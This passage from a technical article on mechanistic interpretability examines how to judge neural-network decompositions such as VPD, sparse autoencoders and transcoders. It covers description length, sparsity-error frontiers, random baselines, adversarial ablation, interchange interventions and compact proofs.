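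The number of living subcomponents depends partly on the definition. When Bushnaq and colleagues instead counted subcomponents that are active at least once per million tokens, they found between 6,500 and 7,000. This count hardly changed when they trained with half, twice or four times as many subcomponents. That is better evidence for a definite set of parts than SAEs usually provide, since the number of SAE latents tends to grow with the dictionary. But each run could still have found different subcomponents.

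If the receiver already has the list of subcomponents, naming 205 of the 9,972 living ones takes about 1,440 bits per token. The list itself is hardly shorter than the network. Each subcomponent has one number for each row and each column of its matrix, or 1,536 numbers in an attention layer and 3,840 in an MLP. The living subcomponents contain between 15 and 38 million numbers in total, compared with about 28 million weights in the original matrices. For any one token, however, a reader must examine only 1% to 3% as many numbers as the full matrices contain.

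### Why minimality leaves circuits grouped

Low L0 and rank one do not guarantee that each subcomponent does a single job. A subcomponent could still combine several circuits, which are sets of weights that each perform one computation. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with a theoretical network whose layers are 21 neurons wide and contain 64 rank-one circuits, only one of which is active at a time. The circuits form eight groups of eight, and those in a group either read from exactly the same neurons or write to exactly the same neurons.

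Suppose that the circuits in one group all write to the direction u and read from the directions v₁ to v₈. Their sum is

uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ + … + uv₈ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂ + … + v₈)ᵀ

which is still a rank-one matrix. A decomposition can therefore have eight subcomponents, one for each group, or 64, one for each circuit. Exactly one subcomponent matters on each input in both cases, so importance minimality gives no reason to separate the circuits. In the grouped version, however, each subcomponent includes seven circuits that the network isn't using.

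The problem also seemed to arise in practice. Some subcomponents in VPD runs took part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the incoming activations pointed along the subcomponent's reading direction or against it.

The frequency penalty is meant to break up such combinations. If a subcomponent matters at s positions in a training batch, each of those positions adds a penalty of

log₂(1 + s)

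so one subcomponent that matters half the time costs more than two that each matter a quarter of the time. In the language model's training, a batch held 64 sequences of 512 tokens, or 32,768 positions. Suppose that the 64 circuits are equally common and that one is active at every position. Each group then matters at 4,096 positions and each circuit at 512:

| | Eight groups | 64 circuits |
|---|---|---|
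| Active subcomponents per input | 1 | 1 |
| Frequency penalty per input | 12 | 9 |
| Bits to name the active subcomponent | 3 | 6 |

The penalty is lower for the 64 separate circuits, but APD's description length is 3 bits shorter for the eight groups because a shorter list needs shorter indices.

The frequency penalty probably had a large influence on training, although Bushnaq and colleagues call it "slightly" superlinear. At the end of training, the two minimality terms summed to 1,102 before being multiplied by the overall weight of 0.0002. The importance term can't be much larger than the L0 of 205, so the frequency term must have supplied about four fifths of the pressure towards sparsity.

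The same pressure could split what is really a single mechanism. If a general mechanism handles two kinds of input that lie along different directions, VPD can lower the penalty by giving each kind its own subcomponent. VPD can keep this split only if removing each piece on the other kind of input leaves the output unchanged, which rules out many splits but perhaps not all.

### Whether the frequency penalty is a code length

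In an optimal code for indices, frequent items get short names. A subcomponent that matters at s of N positions needs log₂(N/s) bits each time the sender names it. The penalty moves in the opposite direction:

| Positions where the subcomponent matters, out of 32,768 | Optimal index, bits per use | Frequency penalty per use |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 1 | 14 |
| 1,024 | 5 | 10 |
| 32 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 15 | 1 |

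The two columns add up to about 15 in every row because log₂ 32,768 = 15. The penalty is therefore roughly a constant minus the length of the optimal index, so it can't be the length of an index.

Bushnaq and colleagues justify it with an argument about the precision of the weights. Writing a subcomponent's numbers with b bits each introduces a rounding error proportional to 2^(−b). The rounding changes the network's output slightly wherever the subcomponent matters, so the total damage grows with s. Keeping that total below a fixed limit requires

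b > (1/n) log₂ s + constant

where n describes how quickly the damage grows with the rounding error. If it grows with the square of the error, then n = 2, and a subcomponent that matters four times as often needs one more bit for each of its numbers.

This is a real code length only when the message for each input includes the weights of the subcomponents that matter on it. In the network with 64 circuits, a subcomponent has 21 + 21 = 42 numbers. A group matters eight times as often as a circuit, so with n = 2 it needs 1.5 more bits per number, or 63 more bits in total. Separating the circuits removes those 63 bits from the message for every input and adds 3 bits to the index, so each message is 60 bits shorter.

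If the sender instead transmits the list of subcomponents once, the eight groups have the shorter description however much data there is. Eight subcomponents take far less space than 64, even with 1.5 more bits per number, and their indices are shorter. The preference for separate circuits therefore depends on repeating the weights for every input. That is reasonable for someone who wants to understand one output without reading about seven irrelevant circuits, but the standard MDL sum counts the hypothesis only once.

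The argument also does little to determine how strong the penalty should be. Bushnaq and colleagues report that they arrived at the penalty's form largely by trial and error, and that its strength needs some tuning for each network.

### Grouping the subcomponents

The merging threshold also applies to grouping rank-one subcomponents into whole components. In the toy networks, Bushnaq and colleagues could see which subcomponents belonged together because they knew the answer. For the language model, they use a clustering algorithm that starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges pairs step by step. It scores each grouping with APD's formula, using the number of groups in place of C. It merges until one group is left, then goes back to the point where further merging stopped shortening the description.

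But they give α a new meaning. The index term is the length of a message to someone who already has the full list of components. The rank term is proportional to the length of a message to someone who has nothing and must receive the weights of each active component. The first message is shortest when there is only one component, since naming it takes no bits, and the second is shortest when the components are as small as possible. The score adds the two lengths, and α determines how much the second one counts.

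Setting α to the number of bits in a rank-one piece would prevent almost all merging. A rank-one piece of a 768-by-768 matrix takes 12,288 bits at 8 bits per number. With 10,000 components, two such pieces would have to be active together more than 99.9% of the time to merge. Any lower threshold reflects a judgement about how to weigh the two receivers.

Bushnaq and colleagues did not explore α carefully, because most subcomponents were already fairly easy to interpret without grouping, and they seldom used the groups in their analysis. The algorithm also compares subcomponents only at the same position in the text, so it can't group the parts of a mechanism that acts on one word and then on a later one. The figure of about 10,000 for the language model therefore counts rank-one subcomponents, and how many components they form is still undetermined.

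## Comparing candidates on sparsity and reconstruction

Description length combines the number of active parts and the reconstruction error in one total. Researchers more often plot one against the other. This avoids having to choose a code but leaves some comparisons undecided.

### Drawing a frontier

To draw a frontier, a researcher trains each method at several sparsity settings and plots L0 against error. One candidate beats another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The unbeaten candidates form the frontier.

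Take two invented candidates, one with 40 active parts and 6% error, the other with 80 and 3%. Neither beats the other. A third, with 90 active parts and 5% error, drops out because the 80-part candidate is better on both counts. The frontier can therefore eliminate candidates before anyone decides how much accuracy is worth, but it can't choose between the first two. That takes a price. If one percentage point of error is worth λ active parts, their scores are

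40 + 6λ and 80 + 3λ

and the 80-part candidate has the lower score when λ is above 13.3.

Some candidates on a frontier don't have the best score at any weight λ on error. For example, a candidate with 60 active parts and 5% error would be on the frontier, because none of the others beats it on both measures. Its score of 60 + 5λ is below the 40-part candidate's only if λ is above 20, and below the 80-part candidate's only if λ is below 10, so no λ makes it the best of the three. Yet a researcher who sets an error tolerance of 5% would choose it, because the 40-part candidate exceeds the tolerance and the 80-part one uses more parts. Fixing λ and setting a tolerance can therefore lead to different choices from the same frontier.

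Description length measures sparsity and reconstruction error in the same unit, bits, but only once the code is fixed. Suppose activation vectors have 4,096 numbers and both original candidates use dictionaries of 25,000 parts. At 21.6 bits for each active part, the 40-part candidate takes 864 bits and the 80-part candidate takes 1,729. With a tolerance of 6%, neither needs corrections, so the 40-part candidate has the shorter description. With a tolerance of 3%, the 40-part candidate has to halve its error. If the errors are bell-shaped, that takes half a bit per number, or 2,048 bits. Its total rises to 2,912 bits, so the 80-part candidate has the shorter description.

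The unit of error also affects how large a gap looks. Bushnaq and colleagues reached a loss of 2.94 using only the subcomponents that matter at each position, compared with 2.71 for the original model. That gap looks small in loss but larger in compute, because the original model had already reached 2.94 after 11.8% of its training compute. Converting loss into compute doesn't change which candidates are on the frontier, since it keeps them in the same order. Switching from reconstruction error to prediction loss can change it, because some errors in the activations affect the output more than others.

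### VPD against transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with two kinds of transcoder by replacing all four MLP layers of the language model at once and measuring the rise in prediction loss. The two kinds were per-layer transcoders (PLTs), in which each latent contributes to the output of one layer, and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), in which a latent can contribute to the outputs of several.

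These parts differ in size and reach, so the result could depend on how one counts them. Bushnaq and colleagues used three counts:

- active parts per module, where a module is one transcoder or one weight matrix;
- active parts used to reconstruct one MLP's output, which allows for CLT latents that write to several layers and for the two matrices that VPD decomposes in each MLP;
- the total number of parameters in the active parts.

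VPD had the smaller rise in loss at a given sparsity on all three measures of sparsity. Counting parameters is much less favourable to VPD than counting active parts. In this model a PLT latent has 1,536 parameters and an MLP subcomponent has 3,840. With ten active parts per module, a PLT uses 15,360 parameters per MLP, while VPD uses 76,800 because it has two modules there. Since VPD still leads when parameters are counted, its lead is not just a result of counting large parts as if they were small.

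VPD's lead may, however, be a result of training. VPD is trained to preserve the network's final output, which the test also measures, whereas transcoders are usually trained to reproduce each layer's output. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore retrained the transcoders to match the final output, and the lead disappeared.

They trained and tested these transcoders under different conditions. With clean inputs, each transcoder receives the original network's activations. With propagated errors, it receives activations altered by the replacements in earlier layers. In another condition, they replaced only one layer at a time.

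| Method and training condition | Rise in loss, same condition | Rise in loss, different condition |
|---|---|---|
| PLT, clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 (propagated errors) |
| PLT, propagated errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 (clean inputs) |
| PLT, one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 (all four layers replaced) |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders match or beat VPD under the condition they were trained for, but most of them do far worse under another. CLTs follow the same pattern. VPD's remaining advantage is that its results hardly change between conditions.

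Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the failures to compensation. A transcoder trained with propagated errors learns both to imitate its own layer and to correct the errors of earlier transcoders. When it receives clean inputs, it still applies those corrections, even though there are no errors to correct. Its low loss is therefore poor evidence that its latents describe what the layer does.

VPD's training helps it somewhat here by removing random sets of subcomponents from random sets of matrices. As Bushnaq and colleagues say, this exposes it to situations resembling both clean inputs and propagated errors. A fairer comparison would include a transcoder trained on a mixture of conditions, but theirs doesn't.

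Closing the gap may also have made the transcoders harder to interpret. In another test, a language model had to pick out the one input that didn't activate a given subcomponent or latent from several that did. The model did about as well with VPD's subcomponents as with latents from ordinary transcoders when Bushnaq and colleagues ignored causal importances below 0.1. It did better with the subcomponents than with latents from the transcoders retrained on the final output.

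### Why a lower L0 can reward the wrong parts

The earlier example of animals and birds shows how the frontier can favour a misleading dictionary. The flat dictionary, with latents for birds and for all other animals, has a lower L0 than the hierarchical one, with latents for animals and for birds. If both reconstruct the activations equally well, the frontier favours the flat one.

An SAE can arrive at the flat dictionary if its animal latent stops firing on birds and the direction of its bird latent comes to include "animal" as well as "bird". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this "feature absorption" in 2024. Someone who looked at the inputs that activate the first latent would see only animals and label it "animal". They couldn't tell from those inputs that the latent misses half of all animals in this example.

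Later work has found that reconstruction scores can mislead too. Mencattini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chanin and others on feature hedging, in which a dictionary with too few latents to represent every concept mixes several into one because this reduces reconstruction error. Hedging therefore improves reconstruction but makes the latents worse, as absorption does with sparsity.

Feature splitting can also push a frontier outwards. To check for it, Bushnaq and colleagues compared transcoders of different sizes and counted two latents as a match if their output directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. In a PLT with about 4,000 latents, 57% had more than one match in a PLT with about 32,000. For VPD, only 2.7% of subcomponents in the smallest run had more than one match in the largest.

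The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because VPD's subcomponents were generally not very similar across runs, and a subcomponent with no match counts as not having split. The stable number of living subcomponents is better evidence that extra capacity does not cause VPD to split its subcomponents.

### The cost of pure latents

Mencattini and colleagues add a third axis to the frontier. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of known concept directions, which lets them measure how closely an SAE's latents match the concepts. Their three quantities are:

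- the rate R, which is L0;
- the distortion D, which is the mean squared reconstruction error;
- the polysemanticity P, which is the average over all latents of 1 − s², where s is the cosine similarity between the latent and the concept it matches best, ignoring sign.

A latent that points along a single concept adds nothing to P. A latent halfway between two perpendicular concepts has s² = ½, so it scores ½. In the toy dictionary {a, b, c}, a and b score 0 and c scores ½, so P = 1/6.

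The rate-distortion-polysemanticity function is then

R*(D₀, P₀) = the smallest R of any SAE with D ≤ D₀ and P ≤ P₀

Lowering P₀ cannot lower this value. The main theorem gives the amount by which the value rises when P must be zero. It relies on the strong assumptions that concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1 and are either present or absent, that the SAE has no constant offset, and that each latent stands for a plain sum of concepts.

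In a pure SAE, one with P = 0, each active latent accounts for one concept and removes one unit of squared error. This gives a simple conservation law:

R + D = average number of concepts per input

Suppose that the best SAE with an L0 of at most k mixes concepts, and that no pure SAE within that limit matches its error. Any pure SAE that does match it must satisfy

R ≥ average number of concepts − δ > k

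where δ is the largest error that a pure SAE can have while still matching the mixed one.

In the earlier example, features A and B occur together on 8% of inputs, and the average number of concepts is 0.2. The mixed dictionary {a, b, c} has an L0 of 0.12 with no error. An exact pure SAE has D = 0, so its L0 must be 0.2. A pure SAE limited to an L0 of 0.12 would have an error of at least 0.08.

The theorem already assumes that no pure SAE reaches the required error with an L0 of k or less, so any pure SAE that reaches it must have a higher L0. The conservation law adds the size of the difference.

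The definition of purity also depends on the list of concepts. If A is "blue" and B is "square", then c is "blue square", which a person can easily understand, but under P it counts as a mix of two unrelated ideas. A list that included "blue square" as a concept would give a different score. P therefore measures agreement with an assumed set of concepts and doesn't show which set the network uses.

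Mencattini and colleagues also worked through every kind of two-latent dictionary for three concepts, i, j and k, and found that feature splitting can lower the error even when there are fewer latents than concepts. Suppose the dictionary starts with pure latents for j and k, and both latents may be active at once. Giving up the latent for k to split j into "i and j" and "j without i" lowers the error if i and j occur together without k more often than k occurs with at least one of i and j absent. Feature splitting therefore does not always mean that a dictionary is too large.

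In a larger experiment, they trained SAEs on 20 artificial concepts in six dimensions, with about 0.6 concepts present per input. They allowed between one and eight active latents and varied a penalty for mixing concepts. The theorem's assumptions don't hold here, because twenty directions can't all be perpendicular in six dimensions, but stricter limits on P still moved the frontier towards higher L0 or higher error.

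They conclude that reducing polysemanticity without losing sparsity or accuracy requires different training data, not a different architecture or optimiser. This holds for an SAE that is already the best possible, but trained SAEs usually are not, so a better training method could improve all three at once.

Mencattini and colleagues' test on pairs of Gemma SAEs, which led them to distrust interpretability ratings, also covered eight other measures. They expected the SAE with the worse L0 and error to score as purer on each measure. Interpretability ratings contradicted this prediction in 89% of pairs for the first type of SAE and 99% for the second. A measure of absorption agreed with it in about 52% of pairs for the first type, which is close to chance. Sparse probing, which checks how well a few latents predict a known concept, agreed most often for the first type, in about 65% of pairs,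 but in only 29% for the second.

As with the ratings alone, these failures may come from the SAEs rather than the measures. The frontier and the ratings mostly agreed on these SAEs. That agreement should reassure a researcher who has no other measures only if an SAE must find the right parts to be rated highly.

### Trained SAEs and random baselines

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (February 2026) first tested four types of SAE on artificial data with 100 dimensions and 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and L0.

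When all features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. BatchTopK, one of the three, had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered between 7% and 9%, largely the most common ones.

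In the second case, four candidates at nearly the same point on the plot had very different parts. The true dictionary, with the right activations, would have reconstructed every vector exactly at the same L0, so it would have ranked above all of them. But the frontier compared only the candidates that training had produced, and did not show that a much better one existed.

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three baselines that keep part of the SAE random:

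- A frozen decoder has random dictionary directions that never change.
- A frozen encoder has random directions for detecting when each latent should fire, and learns only the thresholds and the decoder.
- A soft-frozen decoder starts with random dictionary directions and must keep each one within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its start.

The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens of training text. They included reconstruction and causal editing. For example, an edit replaces some latent activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", and succeeds if it changes the country the model associates with Paris but not the language.

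| Measure | Trained SAE | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU, L0 of 160) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Causal editing (BatchTopK, L0 of 160 or more) | 0.72 to 0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 at an L0 of 160 |

The baselines came closer to the trained SAEs on measures of readability. For BatchTopK, the automated interpretability score was 0.88 with a soft-frozen decoder and 0.90 after full training. Sparse probing with the single best latent for each concept gave 0.70 for both the trained SAE and the frozen decoder at an L0 of 225, and 0.65 for the frozen encoder. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

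The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest baseline but also the least random. Each direction can turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning, but the directions still probably can't closely match a network's features. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the nearest of 73,728 uniformly random directions to any given feature would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with it. Turning that direction 37 degrees toward the feature would still leave the similarity below 0.7.

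A fully frozen decoder leaves 42% of the variance unexplained, compared with 15% for the trained SAE, so training does improve reconstruction. Readability ratings and sparse probing are much worse at distinguishing trained parts from random ones. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. Plotting a random baseline on the same axes would show how much of a candidate's position comes from learning the right directions.

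### Neurons as a baseline

Neurons are also a natural baseline, since a receiver who has the network needs no dictionary. Keeping every neuron gives an exact reconstruction, and switching off more and more of the weakest ones gives a curve of sparsity against error.

Neurons need no separate dictionary, and a rough calculation shows how much that saves. Tigges and colleagues could switch off 92.2% of neuron activations in a large model with little harm. If the same were true of an MLP with 3,072 neurons, 240 would stay active. Identifying them would take about 1,210 bits per token, and recording their strengths at 7 bits each would bring the total to about 2,890. A transcoder with 32 active latents out of 32,768 would need only about 586 bits per token, but its dictionary would take about 352 million bits. If the errors were equal, the transcoder would have the shorter total description after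 about 150,000 tokens, so the saving from not needing a dictionary matters for a small study but is negligible for a large corpus.

This calculation rests on two large assumptions, that the errors are equal and that the number of active neurons is right. Arora and colleagues found that neurons were as sparse as learned dictionaries, which would remove most of the transcoder's advantage here. Bushnaq and colleagues did not include neurons when they compared VPD with transcoders, although they could have run the same test on neurons in the same four layers.

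The case for neurons also depends on whether people can interpret them. Cammarata assigns one main function to roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B. IBTimes UK reports that about 7% have two related functions and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi called the work a meaningful contribution but objected that the 90% figure is not comparable to the 2023 figure of 1.7%.

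GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, allows a closer comparison. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now thinks that about 70% of 500 neurons sampled at random from the model's 307,200 have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. Since the network is the same, the increase must come from better tools, a looser standard or both.

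Neurons that represent several concepts may not be a serious problem for this kind of description. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once, so a message could specify the neuron and which of its concepts is active, using at most one extra bit when there are two. A reader would still have to learn both concepts, which is part of the work that a dictionary of single-meaning latents should remove.

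Neel Nanda worries that explanations based on individual neurons may be incomplete, according to Hindustan Times. A neuron that detects pointed objects might do something quite different in combination with another neuron, and reading each one separately would not reveal it. The same concern applies to latents and subcomponents. Neurons also cover only the MLP layers. Finding parts of attention smaller than a whole head still requires a learned decomposition, and VPD has an advantage there that a comparison limited to MLPs can't measure.

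## Testing whether the parts do the causal work

A candidate decomposition can be compact, sparse and accurate without describing how the network works, because matching the output, parameter faithfulness and causal faithfulness are different properties. A decomposition matches the output if the parts it treats as active on an input reproduce the network's answer to that input. It is parameter-faithful if all its parts add up to the network's weights, and causally faithful if intervening on the parts changes the output as the decomposition implies.

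Parts that add up to the network's weights must match its output when all of them are present, since together they are the original network. Braun and colleagues note that the reverse does not follow, because networks with different weights can behave identically. A decomposition's parts can add up to the weights and match the output but still lack causal faithfulness.

### Expert networks and a remainder

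Braun and colleagues show this with a deliberately bad decomposition. Suppose a network with weights θ* can perform 99 tasks. Someone trains a separate expert network for each task, with the same architecture but without looking at θ*, and calls the experts' weights P₁ to P₉₉. The last part is whatever is left over:

P₁₀₀ = θ* − (P₁ + P₂ + … + P₉₉)

The 100 parts add up to exactly θ*, so parameter faithfulness is perfect. On any input, the expert for that task is enough to match the network's performance, so only one part is active at a time. But the experts are unrelated to how the original network performs the tasks, and the remainder is included only to make the parts sum to θ*.

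A code that counts rank would give full-sized experts a long description, but that does not remove the problem, because the absurd decomposition that Bushnaq and colleagues describe has one low-rank component for each training input and a similar remainder.

Removing parts in different combinations exposes the trick. Take just two experts and a remainder R = θ* − P₁ − P₂, and give the network an input from task 1, for which P₂ and R are supposedly unused:

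| Parts kept | Resulting weights | Answer on task 1 |
|---|---|---|
| P₁, P₂ and R | θ* | right |
| P₁ | P₁ | right |
| P₁ and R | θ* − P₂ | unpredictable |
| P₁ and P₂ | P₁ + P₂ | unpredictable |
| P₁, half of P₂ and half of R | ½P₁ + ½θ* | unpredictable |

If P₂ and R were unused, every row would give the right answer. The last three rows are unpredictable because nobody trained a network with those weights.

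### Three ablation tests

Ablation means removing parts to see what changes. An ablation test is more or less strict depending on which combinations of supposedly unused parts the researcher removes:

- Full removal takes out all the unused parts at once.
- Random removal takes out a random fraction of each.
- Adversarial removal uses an optimiser to search for the fractions that change the output most.

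The experts and their remainder pass the full-removal test, which leaves a single expert in place, but parts that cancel each other can pass it too. Suppose that on some input part A adds 5 to an output and part B subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so both look unused, but removing only A lowers the output by 5. If a random test keeps a fraction r of A and a fraction s of B, the output changes by 5(r − s), or about 1.7 on average, ignoring the sign. An adversary choosing r and s can change it by the full 5. Under these stricter tests, both A and B count as important on this input, which raises L0 by two.

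Random removal can still miss rare failures. Suppose the output breaks only when a test removes more than half of each of ten particular parts and less than half of each of ten others. A random test does that about once in a million attempts. An optimiser can find the combination much sooner if the damage increases gradually as the test gets closer to it.

Bushnaq and colleagues want all combinations to be safe so that explanations of single inputs can be combined into an explanation of the network. If one set of parts explains the network's answer to one input and another set explains its answer to a second, a network containing both sets should still give both answers. The two experts fail this requirement because P₁ + P₂ need not perform either task.

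All these tests assume that mechanisms add together in weight space, which Braun and colleagues call parameter linearity. This assumption held approximately in their toy networks. If it fails in larger ones, no split of the weights will pass the tests.

### VPD under ablation

Bushnaq and colleagues measured the prediction loss of their language model with various parts removed. In every row after the first, they also left out the small difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. The last column shows how much of its training compute the original model had used when it first reached the same loss.

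| What remains | Prediction loss | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important subcomponents and random fractions of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each subcomponent in proportion to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
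| Subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Random removal did less damage than removing every subcomponent with zero importance. This is not very surprising, because random removal leaves about half of each unimportant subcomponent in place. Random removal is useful as a test because it tries many combinations, but averaging the results can hide the combinations that do a lot of damage.

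The adversarial results are much worse. Bushnaq and colleagues measured them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions agree and grows the more they differ. For scale, setting all of the model's weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67.2.

| Steps taken by the adversary | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
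| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 20 optimisation steps by the adversary, the model still produced text that made some sense. By 160 steps, the adversary had wrecked the model's predictions by removing only what the decomposition treats as unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that the decomposition is less robust than they would like. They also call their optimiser relatively primitive, and a better one might do the same damage in fewer steps. The worst case is therefore at least as bad as these figures show.

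### How much robustness to require

Even so, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is the wrong target. In a network with superposition, inactive circuits still add a little interference to the computation. Normally the interference mostly cancels, but an adversary can remove the circuits that push the output one way and keep those that push it the other way.

For example, suppose 500 unused circuits each add 0.01 to an output and another 500 each subtract 0.01. Removing a random fraction of each circuit typically changes the output by about 0.09, but an adversary that removes only the negative ones changes it by 5. A test that demanded complete robustness would therefore count all 1,000 circuits as important on every input, even though the network hardly uses them.

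Bushnaq and colleagues therefore want the adversary to find systematic defects, and in evaluation they make it use the same fractions for every input in a batch. As a practical standard, they also suggest asking which ablations someone would realistically perform. Someone who wanted to erase a model's knowledge of biology might remove the subcomponents that matter in biological texts. That choice is very unlikely to match the noise on some unrelated input, and if it did, the edit would go wrong only on that input.

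The argument is convincing for noise that varies from one input to the next, but it may not explain VPD's own results. The divergence of 25.3 came from an adversary that already had to use one set of fractions for all 65,536 positions in its batch. Some of the damage could still be noise, because the adversary could adjust about 39,000 fractions and might have fitted them to the peculiarities of that batch. Applying the same fractions to new text would show how much of the damage is systematic.

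The practical standard also works best for someone planning a few edits, who can test each of them. It is harder to apply to the claim that the network really consists of these parts, because there is no set list of edits to test. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

A decomposition can also fail because it cuts the parts too finely. Removing two rank-one subcomponents by different amounts is a stricter test than removing a component that contains both. If the two are halves of one mechanism, it may be safe to remove them together but not separately. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this matters much in practice.

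### Swapping values between inputs

Ablation shows whether a part matters on an input but not what the part represents. Researchers can test a hypothesis about what it represents with an interchange intervention. They propose an algorithm the network might implement, run the network on two inputs, and copy some activations from one run into the other. If those activations hold a particular variable of the algorithm, the network's output should change as the algorithm's output would if that variable were changed in the same way.

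For example, a network might receive two pairs of numbers and report whether the numbers are equal in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm first computes L, whether the numbers in the first pair are equal, and R, the same for the second pair. It then answers "yes" if L and R have the same value.

| | Numbers | L | R | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | 3, 3, 5, 7 | true | false | no |
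| Source input | 2, 6, 4, 4 | false | true | no |
| Base input with L from the source | 3, 3, 5, 7 | false | false | yes |

The researcher takes the activations that supposedly hold L in the source run and copies them into the base run. The network should now answer "yes", although it answered "no" to both original inputs. Copying too much would give the source's "no", and copying something irrelevant would leave the base's "no" unchanged.

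If the network and the algorithm agree under all such interventions, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. In practice, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that give the predicted answer. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement alone doesn't locate the variables inside the network. A constructive causal abstraction locates them by assigning each variable its own block of the network's internal values.

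A variable may not correspond to particular neurons, so researchers usually start by applying an alignment map, a reversible function that turns the activations into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and convert the result back into activations. The alignment map acts as a decomposition because it determines which parts can be swapped.

### When the alignment map does the work

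The test is informative only if the choice of alignment maps is limited. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, as long as the swapped values come from real inputs. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can;
- different inputs always give different activations in every layer;
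- some activation in every layer leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

A sufficiently complicated map can work as a lookup table. Each input produces its own activation vector, so the map can encode which input produced it. After a swap, the map can convert the resulting mixture into whatever activations make the network output the algorithm's answer.

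Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, in one experiment on a small three-layer network that compares two pairs. With linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer. This seemed to show where the network stores L and R. With nonlinear maps, accuracy did not fall there. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even in untrained networks with random weights.

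Another experiment tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to", which should continue with "Anna". The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names recur. Nonlinear maps fitted this algorithm almost perfectly to untrained models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million weights. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a complex map gave near-perfect accuracy from the start.

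These maps worked on held-out sentences, so they had not simply memorised their training examples. But they failed on sentences with names that were absent from training. Testing on new kinds of input therefore catches some spurious maps, although the theorem shows that a perfect one would still exist for any countable set of inputs.

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model, which gives this remedy some support. However, small recurrent networks do have such representations. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect linear representations, but otherwise see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. Adding the map's description length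 to the score could set this balance, but the result would again depend on the choice of code.

Even linear maps can succeed for the wrong reason. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, consider a false rule by which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. A language model may have one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the two directions into one coordinate. Swapping that coordinate then carries gender information into the direction that controls the verb, so the model appears to follow a rule it never learned. The researchers found such maps in Pythia-1b.

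The same paper reports a more worrying case, in which the hypothesis is plausible. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might use a variable that records whether to carry a one. If so, changing that variable should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searching with rotations had failed to find this variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map yielded a plane in activation space that passed the interchange test. Yet removing the plane lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model's addition barely depends on it.

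Here ablation revealed a problem that swapping had missed. The ablation result isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, and removing random planes did even less harm, leaving accuracy at 99.12% on average. But a decomposition that passes a test using one kind of intervention should still be tested with the other.

### Compact proofs

Ablation and swapping experiments cover only the combinations that someone tries. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead uses an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. A good explanation should make the proof short and the bound close to the true accuracy, so the method tests simplicity and faithfulness together.

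Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy. The explanation is that the head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

Each proof combines a program that computes a value from the weights with a mathematical argument that this value never exceeds the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by how many arithmetic operations its program performs. They wrote 102 proof strategies, ranging from brute force to ones that use the whole explanation.

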